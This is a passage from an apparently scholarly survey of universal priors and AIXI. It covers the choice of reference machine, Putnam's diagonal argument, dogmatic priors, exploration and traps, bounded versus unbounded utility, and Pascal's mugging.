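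This is good practical advice, because a long and varied record will usually have exposed the false regularities that a strange machine favours. But it can't rule out a hypothesis on which every known regularity holds until tomorrow and then fails, since that hypothesis fits all of science too. Choosing the machine first, without regard to the record, protects the observer because a program for "the pattern breaks after n symbols" then generally has to contain n. A typical number around a billion takes about 30 bits, which makes a break at that point roughly a billion times less probable than no break. Someone who chose the machine after seeing the record could build n into it and avoid this penalty.

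Defenders proposed the universal prior for an observer who knows nothing, which does not describe an observer who starts from all of science. Waiting for data helps only if the data keep coming, and agents whose beliefs affect where they look cannot count on that.

### Holding every universal prior at once

If there is no reason to prefer one machine over the others, an observer could keep the whole set of universal priors and believe only what all of them support. Carnap moved some way in this direction. Sterkenburg quotes Carnap's late view that infinitely many starting functions were still admissible, although they formed a far smaller class than the coherent ones.

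The whole set of universal priors supports almost no predictions. For any record, there is a computable sequence that begins with it and continues with a 1. A prior that gives this sequence a weight of 99.9 per cent and some universal prior the remaining 0.1 per cent is also universal, and after the record it gives a 1 a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. The same construction works for a 0. Rathmanner and Hutter mention this freedom only for short records, but it exists for records of any length if the machine may depend on the record. Although each prior can be used to learn from experience, the set's range of probabilities for the next symbol still runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, whether the record contains ten black ravens or ten million.

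This makes it hard to act. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the next symbol is 0 and costs $1 if it is 1. After ten zeros, the bet's expected value is a gain of about 97 cents under the original small mixture and a loss of about 97 cents under the swapped one. An observer who holds both priors and prefers one action to another only if both agree cannot rank accepting the bet against declining it. An observer who judges actions by their worst expected value will decline both this bet and its reverse. With the whole set of universal priors, this second observer treats every risk as if the bad outcome were almost certain, however strong the evidence against it.

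The priors in a smaller set can come to agree. If the set contains only the two small mixtures, both favour the bet after one more 0. More generally, the observer could admit only machines that some reference machine can imitate with a program of at most 100 bits. Only finitely many programs are that short, so the set contains finitely many priors, and on any computable sequence all of them eventually assign high probability to the right symbols. This observer would start out undecided and become more decisive with experience, which seems a reasonable response to ignorance. But the observer has to choose the reference machine and the limit, and the predictions of up to 2¹⁰¹ priors could take a very long time to agree.

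### Putnam's diagonal argument

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate its prior. The explanation goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Carnap. Putnam thought that a universal method of induction should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable so that people could actually follow it. He proved that no method meets both conditions.

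Take any computable method of prediction, and use it to build a sequence one symbol at a time:

1. Write a 0.
2. Run the method on the sequence so far, and find the probability that it gives to a 1.
3. If this probability is below 1/2, write a 1. Otherwise, write a 0.
4. Return to step 2.

A program can follow these steps, so the sequence is computable. But the method never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above 1/2. It loses at least one bit on every symbol after the first, forever, while a predictor that followed the same steps would lose nothing. If the method's probabilities can only be computed to within 0.01, the limit rises from 1/2 to 0.51, and the argument still holds.

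Laplace's rule shows how simple the troublesome sequence can be. After 0, the rule assigns a probability of 1/3 to a 1, so the next symbol is 1. After 01, the probability is 1/2, so the next symbol is 0. After 010, it is 2/5, so the next symbol is 1. The sequence alternates as 010101…, and Laplace's rule never does better on it than tossing a coin. Neth notes that the sequence is all zeros for a method that always gives each symbol a probability of 1/2.

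Mixing Laplace's rule with the hypothesis "zeros and ones alternate" produces a method that soon learns to predict 010101…. But this new method is also computable, so there is still a sequence it fails to predict, and the same is true of every later repair. Carnap replied to Putnam that his own system covered only simple languages, and that richer ones would need a new inductive logic. A richer language doesn't help if the method remains computable, because Putnam's construction relies only on computability.

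A universal prior does learn every computable sequence. By Putnam's argument, then, it cannot be computable.

### Approximations with no known error

No program can calculate M(x), the probability that a universal prior gives a string x. But M(x) is semicomputable, so a program can produce estimates that rise towards it, though there is no way to tell how close they are. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, also describes a weaker class, the *limit-computable* quantities, whose estimates approach the true value but may move up or down on the way.

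Forecasts are harder to estimate because each one is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts keep rising as the search continues. Suppose a search for programs that print x has so far found a total weight of 0.010, of which 0.001 belongs to programs that continue with a 1. The forecast for a 1 is 10 per cent. If the search then finds a program of weight 0.009 that continues with a 1, the forecast rises to 53 per cent. If it next finds one of weight 0.1 that continues with a 0, the forecast falls to 8 per cent. The observer never knows whether the search is about to find another program that changes the forecast this much.

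Sterkenburg proves that no cleverer procedure could produce estimates of these forecasts that never fall. Suppose one did. A program could then write ones until the estimated probability of another 1 passed 1/2, which must happen eventually because the prior's forecasts converge on a sequence of all ones. The program would then write a 0, begin a new run of ones, write another 0 when the estimate next passed 1/2, and continue in this way forever. Since a program generates this sequence, the prior should eventually predict it well. But because the estimates never fall, each one that passes 1/2 guarantees that the prior's own probability is also above 1/2, so the prior favors a 1 just before each of infinitely many zeros. This contradiction means that the procedure cannot exist, and the forecasts are only limit-computable.

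Weakening the standard of computability doesn't remove the problem. Hutter shows that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all the limit-computable measures, so a universal method for that larger class would not itself be limit-computable.

To make a forecast, an observer has to stop searching at some point. If a rule determines when to stop, the search and the rule together form a computable method, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg argues that if no rule does, it is misleading to say the prior is within effective reach.

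### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that the two standard defenses of universal priors undermine each other. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that different universal priors converge. They answer the objection that universal priors are uncomputable by saying that people can use approximations. But these approximations are computable, and two computable methods need not converge.

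Laplace's rule and its repaired version are a simple example of how the same evidence can lead two observers to total disagreement. As the sequence 010101… goes on, an observer with the repaired version becomes nearly certain of each symbol and nearly certain that the alternation will continue forever. An observer with Laplace's rule keeps giving each symbol a probability of about 1/2, and gives endless alternation a probability of zero. Neth cites a general theorem that if one observer gives positive probability to something another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the possibility that shared evidence will push them towards total disagreement.

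Better approximations than Laplace's rule would learn the alternating sequence, but each cannot learn some computable sequence that another approximation might. When we rely on approximations, the choice of machine and the choice of how to approximate can both make a permanent difference.

Neth doubts that an observer could really believe the universal prior and use the approximation only to report those beliefs, as a defender might propose. He grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could hold such a prior, but a physical being can plausibly represent and act on only a computable one. Lengthening the search every year doesn't avoid the difficulty either. The schedule for lengthening it is itself a rule, so the whole series of approximations forms one computable method.

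Defenders could also require all approximations to exclude the same computable worlds, which would make their predictions converge. Neth objects that the universal prior was supposed to make it unnecessary to exclude any in advance. But the exclusion may matter less than he suggests. Suppose an approximation covers every sequence that a program can produce within a certain amount of computing time per symbol. It learns all of those, so any sequence it fails to learn must take more time to produce. If two approximations cover the same sequences, their predictions will eventually agree on each one, whatever machines defined their weights. Rivals limited to that much computing time could not have produced the excluded sequences either.

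This is the optimality claim again, but with rivals limited by computing time as well as by computability. It is weaker than the original because running a mixture takes far longer than running any one program in it, so the mixture only competes with rivals that have much less computing time. The number of errors the observers make before they agree still depends on the machine.

### The prior as an ideal

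Solomonoff held that his prior could serve as a gold standard for induction even though nobody can compute it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with other ideals that can't be reached in practice. A computer that searched every line of play to the end would play perfect chess. No computer can do this, but Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a much shallower search. Quantum electrodynamics in principle covers all of chemistry, but chemists use simpler methods because the full calculations are too long. Rathmanner and Hutter see little practical difference between a calculation that is too long for any computer and one that no program can complete.

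The comparison is fair in that an unattainable ideal can still guide people. But the rules of chess determine what perfect play is, whereas the ideal predictor depends on which universal machine is chosen. Chess players can also check their progress by winning games, and chemists by comparing their calculations with experiments. An observer who searches longer for programs knows that the estimate of M(x) is improving, but not how far it is from the true value or whether the next forecast will be better than the last.

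Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate a universal prior rules out no computable method, because for any such method one can design a universal machine and limit its running time so that the method counts as an approximation to that machine's prior. He thinks the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. People who build predictors also need to know which hypotheses they can safely leave out, and the universal prior doesn't help them decide.

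Some practical methods resemble a universal prior. Rathmanner and Hutter single out context tree weighting, which predicts each symbol from the few before it. A tree specifies how many recent symbols matter in each situation, and the method averages over all trees up to a chosen depth, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The number of trees grows explosively with depth, but a single data structure lets the method compute the average quickly. Its inventors designed it to compress data, which it does very well. Because it is a mixture, it has its own regret bound, which uses each tree's weight to limit the method's loss relative to that tree and does not depend on any universal prior.

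## Why the guarantee for prediction does not carry over to action

The bounds on prediction error assume that an observer's forecasts do not affect the sequence they see. An agent's choices affect what it sees next, so much of the reasoning behind those bounds no longer applies. Researchers have studied this problem in most detail for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a universal prior to choose its actions.

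### AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The *history* is the record of actions, observations and rewards so far, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action after each possible history. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. Later rewards usually count for less, for example with a weight of 2^(−t) at step t, which keeps the total finite. The *value* of a policy is the expected total of these weighted rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value can be scaled to that range too.

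A hypothesis about the environment is now a program that reads the agent's actions as it produces its output. It gives a probability ν(e | a) that the observations and rewards e will follow if the agent takes the actions a. The universal prior becomes a mixture of such hypotheses:

ξ(e | a) = w₁ν₁(e | a) + w₂ν₂(e | a) + w₃ν₃(e | a) + …

AIXI is the policy with the highest value when ξ replaces the unknown environment. No program can compute it, but the problems below would remain even with unlimited computing power.

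Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the narrower claim that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior. Other agents may still do better in particular environments. The result follows directly from the definition of AIXI, and it is a reason to act as AIXI does only if the prior's weights are reasonable to begin with or experience will correct them.

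### Learning only about the actions taken

Experience corrects part of the prior. The mixture still gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true environment gives it, so AIXI's forecasts of what will follow its own actions become accurate, as does its estimate of the value of its own policy. But Leike (2016) emphasises in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that this guarantee covers only the policy the agent follows. The agent may never find out what other actions would have led to.

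A predictor scores every hypothesis in the mixture against the same record, so weight moves to those that predicted it best. But an agent that acts sees only the record its own policy produces, not the different one a rival policy would have produced.

An example of Hutter's, which Leike repeats, shows that no general regret bound is possible for agents. In one world, pressing the left button at the first step gives a reward of 0 at every step from then on, and pressing the right button gives a reward of 1 at every step. In a second world, the rewards are swapped. Over m steps, an agent that presses left first gets m less reward in the first world than an agent that knew which world it was in, and an agent that presses right first gets m less in the second. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets m/2 less on average in either world. By contrast, a predictor with two equally weighted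 hypotheses loses at most one bit more than a predictor that knows which is true.

No prior could have helped with the two buttons. But AIXI also misses opportunities it could have found with little loss of reward. Laurent Orseau showed this with what he called the "good enough effect". Suppose staying put gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while exploring leads to a run of steps with no reward and then returns the agent to where it started. The run is so long that rewards after it barely affect the agent's choice.

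If AIXI kept exploring forever, its policy would be worth almost nothing each time it set out. AIXI learns the value of the policy it follows, so its estimate of that value would also approach zero. But AIXI always gives the true world at least some fixed weight w, and staying put in that world is worth 1/2, so it can always expect at least w/2. This is a contradiction, so at some point AIXI must stop exploring for good. In a second world that is identical up to that point, but where exploring afterwards leads to much higher rewards, AIXI will go on collecting 1/2 and never find them. Orseau's result applies to every universal prior, whatever its weights.

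### The indifference prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter constructed universal priors that make AIXI behave much worse than this. One of them, the *indifference prior*, is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1.

An ordinary universal machine can be modified to scramble the agent's actions. The new machine reads the first m bits of its program as a key. At step t, it passes on the agent's action unchanged if bit t of the key is 0, and swaps it for the other action if bit t is 1. The rest of the program runs on the ordinary machine, which receives the scrambled actions. The new machine is still universal because, when the key is all zeros, it does whatever the ordinary machine would do.

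When the input is random, each bit of the key is an independent coin toss, so the scrambled action is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent chose. If the agent expects a reward of 0.8 from action 0 and 0.2 from action 1 under the ordinary prior, it expects 0.5 from either under the indifference prior. It can't learn to predict the key from experience, because the bits already used carry no information about the next one. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

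This result is less damaging than it looks. The key must be as long as the agent's lifetime, so the theorem no longer holds if the agent lives longer while the machine stays the same. The new machine also has no programs shorter than m bits, and Leike and Hutter point out that an observer using it has no guarantee of good predictions in the first m steps either. The weakness of the indifference prior is therefore mostly one that universal priors already have when data are scarce.

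### The dogmatic prior

The *dogmatic prior* causes a problem that more data cannot fix. Choose any policy that a program can carry out, such as always doing nothing. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let ν be a world that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent keeps to the chosen policy. If the agent ever departs from it, ν gives a reward of 0 from then on. Leike and Hutter combine the two, using a small number ε:

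ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The new mixture ξ′ is also a universal prior, because it contains ξ and so gives every computable environment some weight.

As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights, which stays at 1 to ε. If ε is 0.01, the punishing world keeps 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, of the total weight, and the ordinary mixture keeps about 1 per cent.

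Suppose the agent expects a value of only 0.02 from the policy, but under the ordinary mixture some other action is certain to bring the maximum reward forever, a value of 1.

| Choice | Value if departures bring punishment (weight 0.990) | Value under the ordinary mixture (weight 0.0099) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the policy | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Depart from it | 0 | 1 | 0.0099 |

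The agent keeps to the policy because it can never expect more than 0.0099 from departing. It will depart only if the policy's expected value falls to about 0.01 or less, when it has almost nothing to lose. A single departure would show whether the threat was real, but the threat deters the agent from trying one.

The agent also forecasts very well, because its predictions of what it will see while following the chosen policy are the same as those of the ordinary mixture. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it guesses correctly. If the chosen policy guesses every third bit correctly and the others incorrectly, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to an average reward of 1/3, while tossing a coin would earn an average of 1/2.

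### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal among policies, just as the mixture is Pareto optimal among predictors. Leike and Hutter later showed that every other policy is Pareto optimal too, so Pareto optimality gives no reason to choose AIXI over another policy.

No policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history that both could reach. We can then build an environment that produces exactly the observations and rewards in that history, and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one A would take, and 0 forever otherwise. Policy A does better than B in this environment. The environment is computable even if A is not, because its program only needs to store one finite history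 and one action.

An environment can surprise a predictor, but it cannot reward one forecast over another except through the score, which depends only on the forecast and the outcome.

### Why there is no invariance theorem for agents

For a predictor, changing the universal machine adds at most a constant number of bits to the total loss. Leike and Hutter's results show that no such bound holds for AIXI. With an ordinary prior, it might soon find an action that gives a reward of 1 at every step, while with a dogmatic prior it might receive 0.02 at every step. The difference in total reward then grows for as long as the agent runs.

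The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 assigns every history at least 1/200 of the probability that the ordinary prior does. In prediction, this factor of 200 adds at most 7.6 bits to the total log loss. For the agent, a similar factor reduces the apparent value of every alternative to its policy, and this continues at every step because the agent never collects the evidence that would remove the factor.

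The result also affects attempts to measure intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same prior as the agent. But Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with one universal prior can score almost as low as possible on a test that uses another. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, and any margin, some universal prior brings the policy's score within that margin of the maximum. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of prior.

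### More natural machines

A defender can reply that nobody would choose a machine with a threat built into it. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines should count as unnatural. To exclude them, they consider a two-way version of the earlier test for natural machines, in which the machine and the reference machine must each be able to imitate the other with a short program.

The dogmatic machine does well on this test. For ε = 0.01, it needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. A program that makes the ordinary machine imitate the dogmatic one has to describe the chosen policy and the value of ε, but "always do nothing" and 0.01 both have short descriptions. A test strict enough to exclude the dogmatic machine would probably exclude many harmless ones.

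Excluding threats can also do harm, because some are real. A person who has never eaten a certain mushroom may be right to fear it. An agent cannot tell from its history whether its fear of an untried action is sensible or dogmatic, so anyone who calls one prior natural and the other contrived must be relying on some knowledge of what the world is like. Even if everyone agreed on the most natural machine, the good enough effect would remain.

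### Adding exploration

Another reply is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Researchers usually judge such agents by *asymptotic optimality*, which requires that, in every computable world, the value of the agent's policy approach the best value still attainable from its current position. The weak form requires this only on average over time. Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, but Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) describes an agent similar to AIXI that achieves the weak form in deterministic worlds, for some ways of discounting later rewards, by exploring from time to time.

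One well-known method is *Thompson sampling*, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* names as a remedy for dogmatic priors. The agent picks one world at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were certainly true, and then picks again. Suppose every ordinary world in the prior has a punishing twin with 99 times its weight. About one pick in a hundred will then be a world without the threat. If the best policy in that world departs from the dogmatic one, the agent will follow it, and a single reward above 0 after the departure will rule out all the punishing twins.

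Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, in the sense that its expected shortfall approaches zero. Its average regret per step also approaches zero in worlds where an agent can recover from its mistakes, under some conditions on discounting.

But exploration can be wasteful even when nothing is dangerous. Leike describes a row of levers in which the first gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of the n others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose n is 100, ε is 0.01 and the agent has 100 steps. An agent that settles for the first lever loses 1 unit of reward compared with one that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 units.

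Other agents explore in different ways. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. If Inq looks only a bounded distance ahead, the value of its policy approaches the best attainable value in every computable world, not just on average. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but it acts at random with a fixed probability. If its prior gives some weight to the true pattern of rewards, it can be set up so that its shortfall from the best attainable value eventually stays below any chosen margin. Kim and Lee cite a proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can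 achieve this for margins below 1/4, so some randomness is necessary.

### Exploration and traps

Some mistakes cannot be undone. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one of which would destroy it, and it presses one at random on 1 per cent of steps. Even if it avoids the dangerous button the rest of the time, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of destroying itself at each step, so its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 0.7 per cent.

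Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that more careful exploration doesn't avoid this problem. They assume that no course of action in the true world brings nearly the maximum reward for ever, since an agent that found one would have no reason to keep exploring. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will eventually either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will eventually be either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for having no recognisable opportunity left to destroy itself.

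An agent cannot rule out every computable world in which some dangerous action has just become the way to lasting reward. If it stopped testing the action, it would fail in one of those worlds, so it has to keep testing forever. If each test has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. This applies to Inq, even though Inq depends on expected information.

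Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. It compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and in a trap where no action earns any reward, all policies are equally good, so a destroyed agent counts as optimal. Leike concludes that in worlds with traps, an agent either falls into one or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero. This is a sensible way to explore a dangerous world, but an agent without a mentor cannot use it, and the mentor must already know which actions to avoid.

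### Optimism

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes a different kind of agent. In the simplest case, the agent starts with a finite list of deterministic worlds. It picks the world in which it could earn the most, among those that still fit its history, and follows the best policy for that world until an observation contradicts it. It then removes every world that the observation rules out and chooses again. A dogmatic threat doesn't deter this agent, because a world that punishes departures offers less than an otherwise identical world that doesn't.

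If the true world is on the list, the agent eventually behaves optimally. Sunehag and Hutter also give a bound on how often it can fall significantly short of that. Suppose there are ten possible worlds and each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that the best conceivable total is 10. The agent then falls more than 0.1 short of the best attainable total on at most about 460 steps.

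This limit grows in proportion to the number of worlds, while the limits for prediction grow only with the logarithm of that number. An observer can pick out one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally weighted deterministic worlds with at most 100 wrong guesses, because each outcome reveals what the right guess would have been. Someone trying to open a lock with 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations learns from each failure only that one combination is wrong, so on average they must try half of them.

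Sunehag and Hutter extend the method to worlds that involve chance and to some infinite classes, but not to the class of all computable worlds. For any history and any next action, that class contains a world in which the action brings the maximum reward forever. An optimist therefore has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Optimism is also dangerous. Suppose that a safe action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, and that pressing a button gives a reward of 1 forever in one possible world and 0 forever in another. An agent that maximises expected reward presses the button only if the good world has a probability above 0.9. The optimistic agent presses it even if that probability is one in a million, because its rule for deterministic worlds ignores probabilities.

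### Missing probability as ignorance

An agent that uses a universal prior must also assign a value to the probability that goes missing when programs stop producing output, because the value of an action depends on every possible result. In prediction, this missing probability can remain a technical detail.

The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument for this and suggest that it is as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what happens next. In an earlier example, a simple machine gave probability 2/3 to another 0 and zero to a 1, with 1/3 missing. On the ignorance interpretation, the missing third could be split between the two symbols in any way, so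 the probability of another 0 could be anything from 2/3 to 1.

Expected value alone may not settle a choice when the probabilities are only partly specified. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives the example of a coin whose probability of landing heads is known only to be between 28 and 70 per cent. A bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails could have any expected value from a loss of 44 cents to a gain of 40 cents. Wyeth and Hutter study a cautious rule under which the agent assigns the missing probability in whichever way is worst for itself, then chooses the action with the highest resulting value. This worst-case value is given by a *Choquet integral*.

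If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst possible future is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. The two readings then give the same value, and AIXI behaves as before. The two values can differ if the lowest reward is above 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe a world with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction each time. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t).

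On the death reading, an agent that always takes the risky action has only a 2^(−t) chance of receiving its reward at step t. Its value is the sum of 2 × 2^(−t) × 2^(−t) over all steps, which is 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the agent at worst receives a reward of 1 instead of 2, which raises the value to 4/3. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 on either reading, so which action is better depends on the reading. The table also shows what happens if we subtract 1 from every reward.

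| Possible rewards | Reading | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Death | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Ignorance | 0 | 1/3 |

On the death reading, subtracting 1 from every reward changes the agent's choice, because death is still worth 0. If all the rewards are negative, death becomes the best outcome, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on the suicidal behaviour of such agents. On the ignorance reading, adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the choice. This is an advantage only if the missing probability isn't a chance of death, since a mortal agent needs to put some value on dying.

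Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. They suggest that one might instead look for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability, as Solomonoff tried to do by rescaling. How one treats the missing probability also matters for dogmatic priors, because a program can penalize an agent for departing from a policy by stopping its output. If the lowest reward is 0, both the death reading and the worst-case rule assign this outcome a value of 0, so the penalty is as effective as before. Rescaling removes this penalty, because programs that have stopped no longer affect the forecasts, but it does not help against a program that keeps running and gives a reward of 0 at every step.

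## Unlikely hypotheses that can decide a choice

A forecaster can ignore a hypothesis with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but in a decision the same hypothesis could outweigh all the others if its payoff were large enough. AIXI is partly protected from this because Hutter limits the size of each reward and gives later rewards less weight. But many people value things with no obvious upper limit, such as the number of lives saved, and a short program can describe an enormous number.

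### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 under the name *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it worth betting on God. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* retells a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger asks a passer-by how likely the mugger is to keep any promise, and the passer-by answers one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). The mugger then offers 100 quadrillion dollars tomorrow in exchange for $20 today. The expected return is 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁷ = $100, so a passer-by who maximises expected money hands over the $20, for an expected profit of $80. The mugger can repeat the offer until the passer-by has nothing left. Money here represents *utility*, a measure of how much an agent values an outcome.

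The passer-by could wait to hear the offer before naming a probability, and give larger promises lower probabilities. A universal prior lowers the probability of larger promises only weakly, because some huge numbers have very short descriptions. Suppose a program for a world in which paying brings 2ⁿ units of utility needs 100 bits plus the bits that specify n. Specifying n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, because the program must also mark where n ends. The weight of this world is then about 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n².

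| n | Payoff, 2ⁿ | Weight, 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n² | Payoff × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.0001 |
| 110 | 1.3 × 10³³ | 6.5 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.08 |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻³⁵ | 73 |
| 130 | 1.4 × 10³⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻³⁵ | 64,000 |

The products keep growing, so their sum has no finite value, even though all these worlds together have a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. If an agent stops adding the products at some point, the last few outweigh everything before them, so the choice depends on where the agent stops.

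More evidence does not solve the problem. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* describes a program that stores all the agent's observations so far and then simulates one long, happy human life over and over. The number of repetitions is far larger than any stack of exponents a person could write out, but it takes few bits to specify. Storing the observations lengthens the program by a fixed amount, however many repetitions there are. In the example above, if the fixed number of bits rose from 100 to a million, the products would still pass 1 when n was slightly above a million.

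### De Blanc's theorem

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc proved that this problem is general. His agent has tested a computable world on finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits the data, and some program can calculate a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities. For a computable utility function, the expected utility of the new input converges only if the function is bounded.

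The proof uses a function B, where B(j) is the largest number that any of the first j programs on a list produces. No computable function can stay above B forever, because some program could then use that function to produce a number larger than the function's bound on that program's output.

For each program that produces a number, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all the data so far and gives the new input an outcome at least that good or that bad. The construction is computable, and so is a lower bound on the hypothesis's probability. B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1, in absolute value, to the expected utility, so the sum cannot converge.

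*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to policies. If a computable utility function has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If it also has no lower limit, they are all undefined. In both cases an agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. Changing the universal machine doesn't help, because the theorem doesn't depend on the exact weights.

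The 2009 theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, since it is like caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of about the people themselves. He leaves open whether the sum converges for other utility functions. He also suggests leaving out some computable worlds, but thinks the simplest solution may be to bound utility.

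### Bounded utility

Suppose the passer-by values no outcome at more than $20 billion. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the mugger's promise is then worth at most $0.00002, and the mugger would have to raise that probability above one in a billion to get the $20. More generally, if the best and worst outcomes differ in value by R, a hypothesis of weight w can change the comparison between two actions by at most wR. A very unlikely hypothesis can then decide a choice only when the other hypotheses leave the two actions nearly tied.

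*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent might one day reach the limit of its utility function, find every action equally worthless and starve. A utility function that approaches its limit without reaching it avoids this but creates another problem. Suppose the value of saving n lives is n/(n + 1 billion). Someone with this utility function would rather save a trillion lives for certain than have a 99.9 per cent chance of saving two trillion and otherwise save nobody. This seems wrong to anyone who thinks that each life matters equally. The limit is also hard to choose, because the agent is open to muggings if it is high and indifferent to things that seem worth having if it is low.

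An agent with a bounded utility function may still have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent should take an action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. This would happen if taking the action at step t were worth 1 − 2^(−t) and never taking it were worth nothing. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future barely affect it.

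### Penalties on influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed changing the probabilities instead. If a mugger can harm 20 quadrillion people, hardly anyone is in a position to prevent it, so a person should think it very unlikely, perhaps one in 20 quadrillion, that they are the one who can. The probability then falls in proportion to the number of people at stake.

If the payoffs in the table are numbers of people, this penalty multiplies each product by 2^(−n), leaving 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n². The sum over all n is only about 10⁻³⁰. The penalty weakens the guarantee on prediction modestly, because dividing a hypothesis's weight by 10³⁰ adds about 100 bits to the regret bound.

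Hanson's penalty doesn't follow from the universal prior. A program that predicts one person's observations has to pick that person out, which takes about log₂ n bits for a typical member of a population of n. But "the one who meets the mugger" may be a much shorter description, so an agent who wants the penalty has to add it to the prior. By de Blanc's theorem, any penalty that makes every expected utility converge for an unbounded computable utility function must make some weights so small that no program could compute a positive lower bound for each hypothesis's weight. This changes the prior much more than choosing another universal machine does.

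The penalty also applies to influence that people may actually have. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that a solution to global warming could affect billions or trillions of future people, so under the penalty humanity would have to start out nearly certain that it can do nothing about the problem. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* raises another difficulty, that a world might contain huge numbers of beings who can suffer but cannot act. Hanson's reasoning depends on how rare it is for an agent to have so much influence, so it may not apply to these beings.

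*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* nevertheless recommends making the probability fall in proportion to the payoff. An agent following this rule treats a request for $20 the same as 2,000 requests for a penny, each promising 1/2,000 as much. If the probability fell faster than the payoff rose, the agent might accept all the small offers and reject the large one, even though the total money requested and the total payoff promised were the same.

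### Faulty probabilities or a faulty rule

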